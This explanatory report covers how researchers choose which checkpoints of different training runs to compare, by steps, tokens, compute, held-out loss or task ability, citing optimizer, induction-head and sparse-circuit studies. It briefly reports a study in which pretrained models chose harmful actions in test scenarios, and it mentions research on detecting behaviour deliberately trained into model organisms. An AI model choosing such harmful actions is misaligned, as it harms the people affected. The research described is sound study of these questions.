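# Choosing comparison points between training runs by step, loss or capability level

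## Training runs, checkpoints and why the comparison point matters

A comparison point is the rule a researcher uses to decide which saved versions of two AI models from different training runs to compare. Researchers need this rule because, throughout training, a model's predictions improve, its internal structure changes, and whatever they want to measure usually changes too. A difference between two models may therefore come from the training method, or only from one model being further along. To separate these causes, researchers match the models on the amount of training, the quality of their predictions, or the level of some ability. The choice can change the size of the result, and sometimes its sign.

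### Steps, tokens and compute

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training run is the whole process of training one model under a fixed recipe. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and uses a formula called the optimizer to change the weights slightly and reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run.

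In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied fifty language-model training runs: ten at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run took 143,000 steps and left 154 checkpoints, one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps and then one every thousand steps. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and which data goes into each batch. Even so, the final models of one size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose error spiked during training. Some of the difference between any two single runs is therefore due to chance, whichever comparison point is used.

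There are three common ways to say how much training a model has had. Steps count the weight updates. Tokens count the text, and equal the number of steps times the sequences in a batch times the tokens in a sequence. In the fifty runs above, that is 143,000 × 1,024 × 2,048, or about 300 billion. Compute counts the arithmetic operations, and the usual estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

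This estimate of about six operations per parameter per token became standard through *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a documentation page for a database of AI models, explains the reasoning. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each weight should change takes about four more. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens therefore needs roughly 7 × 10²⁰ operations. The rule is approximate. A more detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) came out 12 to 20% higher for three Llama 2 models.

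Two models can match on one of these measures and differ on the others. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models that were both trained on about 6.3 trillion tokens in their first phase. The first took 3 million steps, while the second took 1.5 million with batches twice as large. The second is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token. It uses 3.8 billion of its 32 billion weights, while the first model uses all 8.6 billion. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, which counts only the weights in use, the second model needed less than half the compute of the first. The two models are therefore token-matched (compared after the same amount of training text) but not step-matched or compute-matched.

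The compute count also depends on the type of training. Developers usually fine-tune a finished model, or train it further for a narrower purpose. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and the factor of six still applies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one prediction pass for writing the answers, another for checking them against a reference copy of the model, and the usual six operations for training on them. The total is about ten operations per parameter per token, so RL uses more compute than SFT for the same model and number of tokens.

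### Held-out loss and learning-rate decay

Loss is the standard measure of prediction error. To compute it, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages over the text. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% on the correct token, and a loss of 2.7 to about 7%, so lower is better. Held-out loss is measured on text excluded from training, so memorisation gives the model no advantage. Because loss is averaged over tokens, two losses are comparable only if both models split the text into tokens the same way. *ZEMA* (2026), a study of a new optimizer, gives a similar warning about its own figures.

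Loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after an initial transient, they could fit the curve with a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of the number of steps. The constant depends on model size, and further training cannot bring the loss below it.

The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, also shapes the loss curve. Most recipes raise it briefly at the start and reduce it towards the end. This planned reduction, called learning-rate decay, lowers the loss quickly. In the run described in *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, the learning rate stayed at its peak between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, and the loss barely moved, so an observer thought the run had stalled. Nearly all the remaining improvement came during the decay that followed. A checkpoint from the flat stretch is therefore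 not equivalent to a finished model, even one trained for the same number of steps. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that decay can even reverse the ranking of two optimizers.

### Why researchers compare runs

The simplest reason to compare training runs is to find the recipe that gives the best model for the money. This report focuses mainly on comparisons meant to show whether a training method changes what a model computes or how safely it behaves.

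In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed. Many settings of a neural network's weights can fit the data well, and different optimizers can lead to different ones. In one of their experiments, small networks learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task one after another. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimizer forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained with the more common AdamW, and represented what they had learned in fewer dimensions. Because the optimizers learn at different speeds, the experimenters ended training on each task according to test error rather than after a fixed number of steps.

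Comparing architectures raises the same kind of question. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's workings become easier to follow when most of its weights are forced to be zero. They measured the size of the model's circuits, where a circuit is the smallest part of the network that still performs a given task. Across a set of simple programming tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of comparable loss.

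In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied what the text contained about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable and a harmful action. On the main set of questions, the baseline model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, while a model trained with extra documents showing AI systems behaving well chose it 9% of the time. The comparison is close to token-matched because the extra documents lengthened training by about 1%.

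Fine-tuning studies often match models on ability or behaviour before comparing them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with SFT at similar performance on a newly taught task, and found that the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied whether the training method affects how easily researchers can detect odd behaviour in model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show such behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods. A model that shows the behaviour more often may be easier to catch for that reason alone, which would confound the comparison. The team therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until most variants showed the behaviour at nearly the same rate, and found that detection still varied widely.

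Each of these studies measures a property (forgetting, circuit size, harmful choices or ease of detection) while holding something else equal. An example with made-up numbers shows how much the result can depend on the choice of what to hold equal.

### An invented example

The two runs that follow are invented, and the numbers keep the arithmetic simple. Runs A and B train models of the same size on the same text with different optimizers. With t for the number of steps in thousands, their held-out losses are

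- run A: 2 + 3/√t
- run B: 2 + 3/√(2t)

Both curves have the shape that Kaplan and colleagues described, a constant plus a shrinking term. Run B needs half as many steps as run A to reach any given loss.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a probe score between two training runs, A and B. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to see how well some piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word, can be read from it. The score rises by 2 points every thousand steps in run A and by 3 in run B. On some task, such as answering simple questions, the model in run A passes a chosen threshold at step 27,000 and the model in run B passes it at step 18,000.

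A researcher has the checkpoint of run B at step 18,000 and needs a partner for it from run A.

| Held equal | Checkpoint of run A | Checkpoint of run B | Probe score, A | Probe score, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18,000 (loss 2.71) | 18,000 (loss 2.50) | 36 | 54 | B leads by 18 |
| Loss | 36,000 (loss 2.50) | 18,000 (loss 2.50) | 72 | 54 | A leads by 18 |
| Task threshold | 27,000 (loss 2.58) | 18,000 (loss 2.50) | 54 | 54 | Tie |

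Every row uses the same checkpoint from run B. One researcher with these files could report that the new optimizer makes grammar easier to read off, another that it makes it harder, and a third that it makes no difference, all without making a measurement error.

The reversal happens because run B lowers the loss twice as fast as run A but raises the probe score only one and a half times as fast. Run A therefore needs twice as many steps to reach the same loss, and by then its probe score is higher than run B's. Run B also improves on the task one and a half times as fast, so the probe scores tie when the runs are compared at equal task performance. Choosing a step other than 18,000 would not change these results, since run B's probe score leads by three to two at every equal step and run A's leads by four to three at every equal loss.

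In the fifty runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, most probe scores climbed steeply until about step 10,000 and then levelled off, at least in the larger models. Even so, which of two real runs is ahead can depend solely on how training is measured. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, on two small language models. At equal data, Muon had the lower loss averaged over the run, by 3.25% and 4.46%. But each Muon update took longer, and at equal training time AdamW was ahead by 6.96% and 3.38%. The tests used small models and an unoptimised version of Muon on a single chip, so they do not settle which optimizer is better at large scale.

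### The question behind each rule

Matching runs by steps, tokens or compute shows what a given amount of training achieves. In the invented example, 18,000 steps with the second optimizer yield 18 more points on the probe, which matters to someone choosing a recipe under a fixed budget. Part of the gain may come simply from the second model being a better predictor by then.

Matching by loss shows how models differ at equal prediction quality. In the invented runs, grammar is easier to read off in the model trained with the first optimizer, though that model took twice as many steps to reach the same loss. Grokking, a late jump to correct answers on unseen cases long after a model fits its training cases, suggests that models with equal loss can still differ internally. Loss is also a post-treatment variable, meaning that the training method being compared affects it.

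Matching models on a task score, or on how often they show a trained-in behaviour, lets researchers see how the models differ at equal ability or equal strength of behaviour. Exact matches are rare, so researchers need a procedure for choosing pairs. *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere* (2026), a fine-tuning study, chose most of its pairs by searching the checkpoints of both runs for the two with the closest scores on a set of 224 programming problems. It broke ties by loss and then by preferring earlier checkpoints, and it allowed a score gap of at most one percentage point.

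Some studies follow models through training instead of comparing one pair of checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints from each of several models, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, to see when each ability appears and whether the order is the same across models.

These uses lead to four positions on how to choose the comparison point. Advocates of equal training pair checkpoints after the same number of steps, tokens or operations, which the experimenter controls directly. Advocates of equal loss pair checkpoints that predict the same held-out text equally well, so that a difference in overall prediction error cannot explain a difference in the property of interest. Advocates of equal capability pair checkpoints with the same score on a chosen task, or the same rate of a trained-in behaviour, because they think differences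 in that level are most likely to distort the comparison. Advocates of whole curves measure the property at many checkpoints of each run and compare the curves, plotted against steps, loss or a task score.

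## The case for matching by steps, tokens or compute

The main argument for matching checkpoints by the amount of training is that an experimenter can set that amount before the run starts. Loss, task scores and the rate of a trained-in behaviour are known only afterwards, and the training method affects all of them. A researcher who has planned to compare both models at 300 billion tokens cannot wait for the results and then choose the comparison point that most favours the new method.

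Matching by tokens has a further advantage when both runs use the same text in the same order, because at any equal token count the two models have trained on the same documents. At equal loss, the model whose loss falls more slowly has usually trained on more text, and the extra text could cause a difference in the models' knowledge.

Akhtar and colleagues' benchmark of the optimizers AdamW and Muon shows how tight this kind of control can be. For each of five random seeds, they started both optimizers from matched weights and trained on the same data in the same order. They had chosen each optimizer's settings from 23 candidates in short trial runs. They finalized all training, settings and analyses of the loss curves before opening the final test data.

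Besides showing what a fixed budget can achieve, matching runs by equal training requires no benchmark to decide which models to compare. Matching by capability requires a task, and matching by loss requires a held-out text, which may resemble one run's training data more than the other's. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they combined model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the training text varied, they ruled out comparing the models by their loss on a fixed text. Instead, they trained the combinations at set amounts of compute, up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The scores were noisier than loss would have been, but they didn't determine which models were compared.

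### Equal data or equal time

"Equal training" can mean equal data or equal time, among other things, and on language tasks the choice between those two determines whether Muon or AdamW performs better. Akhtar and colleagues also tested the two optimizers on two image-classification tasks, one with balanced classes and one in which some classes had a hundred times as many examples as others. The table shows which optimizer had the lower loss, and by how much.

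| Task | Average loss, equal data | Average loss, equal time | Loss at the end, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7M parameters | Muon by 3.25% | AdamW by 6.96% | AdamW by 3.56% |
| Language, 33.6M parameters | Muon by 4.46% | AdamW by 3.38% | AdamW by 0.73% |
| Images, balanced | Muon by 16.98% | Muon by 19.68% | Muon by 39.71% |
| Images, unbalanced | Muon by 22.44% | Muon by 22.31% | Muon by 41.09% |

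When trained on the same amount of data, Muon also does better than AdamW on images, with lower loss on the final test data in all 20 pairs of runs. AdamW's 0.73% lead on the larger language model is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The reversal on language happens because each Muon update takes longer to compute. Muon reshapes the update for a whole matrix of weights through repeated matrix multiplications, whereas AdamW scales the update for each weight separately. In these tests, the optimizer took 56 to 70% of training time with Muon and 6 to 9% with AdamW, so Muon processed only 34 to 47% as much data per second as AdamW. Muon learned enough extra from each example to make up for this on images, but not on language.

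The usual estimate of compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves out the optimizer's work. By that estimate, an equal-data comparison of two optimizers on the same model is also an equal-compute comparison, and Muon's extra computation shows up only in the training time. But training time also depends on the chip and the code. In a single trial on the larger language model, Akhtar and colleagues cut Muon's rounds of matrix multiplication from five to three, which reduced training time by 22% and made the average loss less than 1% worse. Faster code would change the result of an equal-time comparison even if what each model learned from each token stayed the same. Matching by time is therefore useful to someone who pays for the chips but a poor choice for studying what the models learn.

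Tuning also counts toward the budget. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the average loss if a researcher could try only some of the 23 candidate settings, drawn at random. With one try, it was worse than the best available by 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten tries, the gap was under 1% for both. A study that tries only one setting per optimizer may therefore put Muon at a disadvantage, even if both runs use the same tokens.

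### Equal tokens or equal compute

A larger model uses more compute per token, so models of different sizes can't be matched on both tokens and compute. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 language models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, through every stage from raw text to reinforcement learning. The models in the comparison below were first trained on between 80 and 320 billion tokens of educational web text, then on 50 billion more tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical, and then on 100,000 question-and-answer examples in supervised fine-tuning. Every run completed its learning-rate decay, and the team studied only final checkpoints.

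The scores are the percentage of maths problems each model solved with a single answer after supervised fine-tuning.

| Held equal in the first stage | Tokens, 1B model | Tokens, 4B model | Score, 1B model | Score, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 320 billion | 80 billion | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| Tokens | 80 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Tokens | 160 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 | 22.0 |

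The small model scored higher at equal compute, but the large one scored much higher when both had trained on 160 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning raised every score without changing the order, and the small model then led by 20.1 to 15.7 at equal compute and trailed by 17.5 to 27.8 at 160 billion tokens. The gaps were smaller on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, where the small model led by 25.3 to 24.8 at equal compute and trailed by 23.8 to 27.9 at 160 billion tokens.

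Part of the explanation is that the 4-billion-parameter model uses four times as much compute as the smaller model when both train on the same number of tokens. Matching by compute compares how well the models use a fixed computing budget, while matching by tokens compares how well they use a fixed supply of text. But the size of the budget matters as well as the unit. At 80 billion tokens, the large model scored slightly lower despite its extra compute. Doubling the tokens to 160 billion nearly doubled its score, while the small model gained less than a point. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size helps only once the first stage of training is long enough.

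The small model's win at equal compute may therefore hold only at that budget. To match the compute of the large model at 160 billion tokens, the small one would need 640 billion, twice the longest run in the study. It gained only 1.3 points between 160 and 320 billion tokens, so another doubling would probably not lift it from 14.1 to 22.

The two models' compute was also equal only in the first stage. Both were then trained on the same 50 billion extra tokens, which took four times as much compute for the larger model. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, the two stages together took about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations for the small model and 3.1 × 10²¹ for the large one. The small model did better with about 30% less compute, so counting both stages would strengthen the result. In another study, counting only the first stage could just as easily produce a false result.

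### Internal changes that follow the token count

A different kind of argument for matching by tokens comes from interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. If some internal changes happen after a certain number of tokens regardless of model size, then models trained on the same number of tokens are at the same stage of those changes.

The best-known example is the induction head. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recounts that the models at first predicted from token frequencies and gained nothing from the repetition.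 The heads then formed within a narrow window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Later papers give slightly different ranges, some as early as 1 to 3 billion.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues extended this to other components. They used Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and tracked four kinds of attention head that help with simple tasks, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. The heads that copy the right name into the answer emerged at 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. Van der Wal and colleagues later found that the random seed also made little difference to timing.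 Their models stopped answering at random around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens.

For events such as the formation of induction heads, matching models of different sizes by compute would be misleading. A 12-billion-parameter model needs about 170 times as many operations per token as a 70-million-parameter one. When the small model has seen 2 billion tokens, a compute-matched checkpoint of the large one has seen only about 12 million and has not yet formed induction heads. A researcher could mistake this difference for an effect of model size.

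The Pythia results could not separate tokens from steps, however. Every model in the family used the same batch of about 2.1 million tokens, so equal tokens were always equal steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch. They trained small models on a billion tokens each, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and sequences of 4 to 2,048 tokens, and recorded when induction heads began to form. Combining their own models with Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

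steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference, which supports the earlier findings. The formula's predictions, converted to tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values.

A larger batch therefore brings induction heads earlier in steps but later in tokens. Doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by about 23%, but each step now uses twice as much text, so the number of tokens rises by about 55%. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives the following:

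| Batch | Steps until heads form | Tokens until heads form |
|---|---|---|
| 64 sequences | about 1,700 | about 110 million |
| 128 sequences | about 1,300 | about 170 million |

At step 1,500, only the large-batch model has begun to form induction heads, but at 140 million tokens, only the small-batch model has. Two researchers comparing these runs could report opposite effects of batch size if one matched them by steps and the other by tokens.

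The build-up to the jump seems to be gradual. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which pieces of training text contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, with no cluster around the jump. The experimenters also swapped influential pieces from earlier and later in training into the 100 steps in which the heads emerged, and pieces from every period worked better than random ones. The study concludes that the model accumulates what it needs steadily, and that the jump comes once the number of training tokens passes a threshold. Together with the formula, this suggests that a given recipe has a token threshold, which moves when the batch size or sequence length changes. Matching by tokens is therefore a good guide to the stage of training for runs that share these settings, even if the models differ in size.

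### When one method learns faster

The main objection to comparing runs after equal training is that the faster learner will be at a later stage. In the benchmark by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon took a lasting lead of at least 1% over AdamW within the first 5% of the language runs. After that point, any comparison at equal data is between a better predictor and a worse one, so a difference in circuit size or probe score could come from that lead alone. Some researchers compare Muon and Adam at equal loss for this reason.

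Defenders of equal training reply that faster learning is part of the method's effect. A developer who switches to Muon and keeps the same amount of data gets a model that has learned more. If that model gives more harmful answers, users will receive them whether the optimizer caused them directly or by speeding up learning. Using an earlier checkpoint of the faster model for the comparison would mean evaluating a model that nobody plans to release.

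The reply is convincing when the question is what will happen if a developer adopts the method. It does not help a researcher who wants to know whether Muon leads to different circuits from AdamW, because a difference at equal tokens could mean that Muon builds the same circuits sooner. Similarly, Aoyama and colleagues do not know whether models that form induction heads earlier end up with the same solution as the others. Their results do show that earlier is not always better. Increasing the batch size up to 64 sequences made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss, but beyond 64 the final loss rose again.

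The objection matters more when the property of interest is changing quickly. Near an abrupt event, a small lead in training can account for the entire result, as in the two batch sizes above, where one model had begun to form induction heads and the other had not, although both would have them a few hundred steps later. The probe scores that van der Wal and colleagues measured in their larger models had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, so a moderate lead after that point would change them little. A researcher can check this by measuring the property at slightly earlier and later checkpoints of each run. If the difference between the methods is much larger than the change across those checkpoints, a small lead in training is unlikely to explain it.

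### Models from different developers and years

Matching by compute works best when one team trains both models and counts the operations in the same way. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, and outsiders' estimates can be far off. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a similar release by OpenAI by publishing the loss of Anthropic's models since the first Claude, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer.

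That was less than many observers had assumed. After the announcement, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, lowered an earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of one group of Claude models. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed 10²⁶. Anyone who had matched Claude to another company's model by estimated compute could therefore have chosen the wrong model.

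Even exact compute figures would not solve the problem, because the same compute produces a better model each year. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that total training compute now tracks capability much less well than loss does. This is an objection to using one run's compute as a measure of the resulting model. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

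Estimates of how quickly training becomes more compute-efficient vary widely. In the small models that Patel and Han trained, switching from the text collections of 2019 to those of 2025 helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to newer model recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) cites an older study of models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold each year. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which also counts improvements in fine-tuning, puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year. Over two years, the older estimate implies a 9-fold fall and the newer one a 256- to 3,600-fold fall. With estimates this far apart, a researcher cannot reliably correct an equal-compute comparison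 for the age of the models.

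## The case for matching by loss

Held-out loss avoids some of the trouble with compute figures, because anyone who can read two models' probabilities on the same text can measure it, even if the developers keep their training budgets secret. It also reflects what the training achieved and not only what went into it. The argument for matching by loss has three steps:

1. Loss summarises how much a model has learned.
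2. Models with equal loss behave alike, whatever their size and however long they trained.
3. If two models with equal loss still differ in some property, the difference therefore comes from the training method, and not from one model being further along.

Spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic each help a model predict some of the tokens in a text, so learning any of them lowers its average loss. If a model's total loss on the correct answer to a test question is ℓ, it gives that answer a probability of e^(−ℓ), so a lower loss makes the model more likely to produce that answer. But researchers usually report an average loss over all kinds of text, and exam answers make up very little of that text. Experiments are needed to show whether that average also predicts exam scores.

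The conclusion depends on evidence about model size and length of training. If a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly behave alike when their losses are equal, then size and length of training affect behavior only through loss. A training method that makes models behave differently at equal loss must therefore be doing something other than what a larger model or longer training would do.

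### Evidence from models of different sizes

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They compared checkpoints from six sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same 300 billion tokens of training text, but their batch sizes and numbers of steps differed. The team matched checkpoints by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss.

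Xia and colleagues followed individual next-token predictions through training and sorted them by whether they were still improving, had settled or were getting worse. When they plotted these predictions against perplexity, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. Regardless of model size, perplexity also predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They concluded that perplexity is a better guide to a model's behaviour than its size or training compute.

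They also found that the agreement was weaker on text generated by subtracting a large model's probabilities for each token from a small model's, which favours tokens the small model finds more likely than the large one does. This text was grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". The smallest model kept improving on it throughout training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved and then got worse, and the larger ones mostly got worse. Loss on this text followed overall perplexity less closely than loss on other generated text did, so equal overall loss is weaker evidence of equal behaviour when a study uses unusual text.

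Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and scored them on 12 tasks in English and Chinese, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and maths word problems. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On each task, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss.

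The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each completed its own learning-rate decay, and the team plotted only its final checkpoint. These points also fell on one curve per task, so the result does not depend on comparing unfinished runs.

Across the checkpoints of the three large models, the rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.80 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, to −0.996 on trivia. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. These correlations are weaker evidence than the overlap of the curves, because loss and scores both improve during almost any run and would be strongly correlated even if the larger models scored somewhat higher at the same loss.

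Scores improved from the start on eight of the tasks. On the other four, every model answered at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths problems. Other researchers had suggested that sudden jumps like this come from marking each answer as either right or wrong. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the two sets of exams with smoother measures, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer, and still found the threshold.

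The threshold affects how closely a researcher needs to match losses. Above a loss of 2.2, these four tasks cannot distinguish any two models. Just below it, a small error in matching could look like a difference in ability. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four tasks, so the evidence that these tasks follow a single curve comes only from the three large models.

Du and colleagues used the same text, tokenizer and architecture throughout, and their finding holds under those conditions. A loss of 2.2 has no special meaning for another tokenizer or mixture of text. They also used training loss, which stays close to held-out loss as long as a model rarely trains on the same passage twice.

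To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the published plots for Meta's LLaMA models at four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most points again fell on one curve. The exception was the largest model, which did worse than the smaller ones at the same loss when that loss was above 1.8. These points cover only the first 10% of its training tokens. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published plots distorted them, but had no intermediate checkpoints to test this.

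A more general worry is that one average can hide several skills. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of points, where each sequence followed its own hidden rule. They cut the sequences into pieces, mixed the pieces together and labeled each piece to show which sequence it came from. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that sequence.

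The models learned to predict the second point after a label much earlier in training than the first. To predict the first point, the model has to look up what the label refers to, but it can work out the second from the first. Separate circuits handled the two predictions. The team saw a similar gap on a translation task in checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model.

Although Daniels and colleagues were not comparing models at equal loss, their result suggests how two runs might reach the same average loss with a different balance of skills. For example, one run might be better at looking things up and the other at continuing a pattern. Researchers can check for this by calculating the held-out loss separately for different kinds of token.

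### Two optimizers at equal loss

Matching by steps left open whether Muon differs from Adam in kind or is only further along in training. In *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this for one property by measuring it at matched steps and at matched loss. They asked why a single Muon update lowers the loss more than an Adam update does. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model on web text with each optimizer, after searching for the best learning rate for each.

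An update moves the weights in a direction in which the loss slopes downwards. But the slope usually flattens or turns upwards along the way, and this curvature cancels part of the gain. To a good approximation,

fall in loss ≈ gain from the slope − ½ × (size of update)² × sharpness,

where sharpness is the curvature in the direction of the update. The gain from the slope was similar for the two optimizers, and so was the size of the updates. The sharpness was not: Adam's updates ran into more curvature than Muon's. How much more depended on the comparison point.

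| Held equal | Average sharpness of Adam's updates ÷ Muon's |
|---|---|
| Steps | 2.94 |
| Validation (held-out) loss | 1.76 |

The ratio is larger at equal steps because sharpness falls during training with either optimizer, and at any given step Muon has reached a lower loss. Its sharpness is low partly because of the kind of update it makes and partly because it is at a later stage of training. Matching by loss removes most of the second effect. The difference in stage seems to have inflated the ratio by about two thirds (2.94 / 1.76 ≈ 1.67), but this figure is rough because the two averages cover different pairs of checkpoints.

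Adam's updates encounter more curvature whether runs are matched by steps or by loss, so matching by steps would have correctly shown which optimizer's updates encounter more but misstated the size of the difference. Even the loss-matched difference may reflect more than the choice of optimizer, because Adam needs more steps to reach the same loss, and those extra steps could affect sharpness in ways that loss does not capture. Choosing checkpoints by loss can also introduce a bias, because the optimizer affects the loss.

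In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on artificial texts that varied in how much some words dominated. They averaged the sharpness over all the steps of each run instead of matching by loss. On a scale where Muon's sharpness on the most even text is 1, Muon's rose to 1.25 on the most uneven text, while Adam's rose from 1.63 to 2.38. They conclude that uneven data widens the gap between the optimizers. But if uneven data also puts Adam further behind in loss, some of the widening could come from that. Comparing the same runs at equal loss would show how much.

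### Sparse and dense models at equal loss

Matching by loss is especially useful when a method makes models worse at prediction. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each update, until only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero in the sparsest models. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero raised the loss and shrank the circuits. Comparing such a model with a dense one of the same size would not show whether its circuits were small because the model was more neatly organized or because it had learned less.

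The team matched on loss twice. They first chose a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the Python code used for training. Then they took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they pruned every part of both models that wasn't needed to reach a set loss on that task. They repeated this for a range of task losses, and the 16-fold difference in circuit size held throughout.

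The 16-fold difference is between models of equal quality and doesn't account for compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability, so at equal compute the dense model would be far better at prediction.

Matching by loss also cannot fix a faulty measurement of the property of interest. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for how well people can understand a model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated their comparison on three simple language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits at equal task loss. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found several signs that the circuits may not reflect what the full models do.

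In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The resulting circuit was right more than 95% of the time with only about 30 nodes (single neurons or channels), compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can apparently assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

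Another test used sentences with two names, followed by a pronoun for the first person named. During pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people were the same sex, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on the original sentences. Many of them gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on the same-sex sentences.

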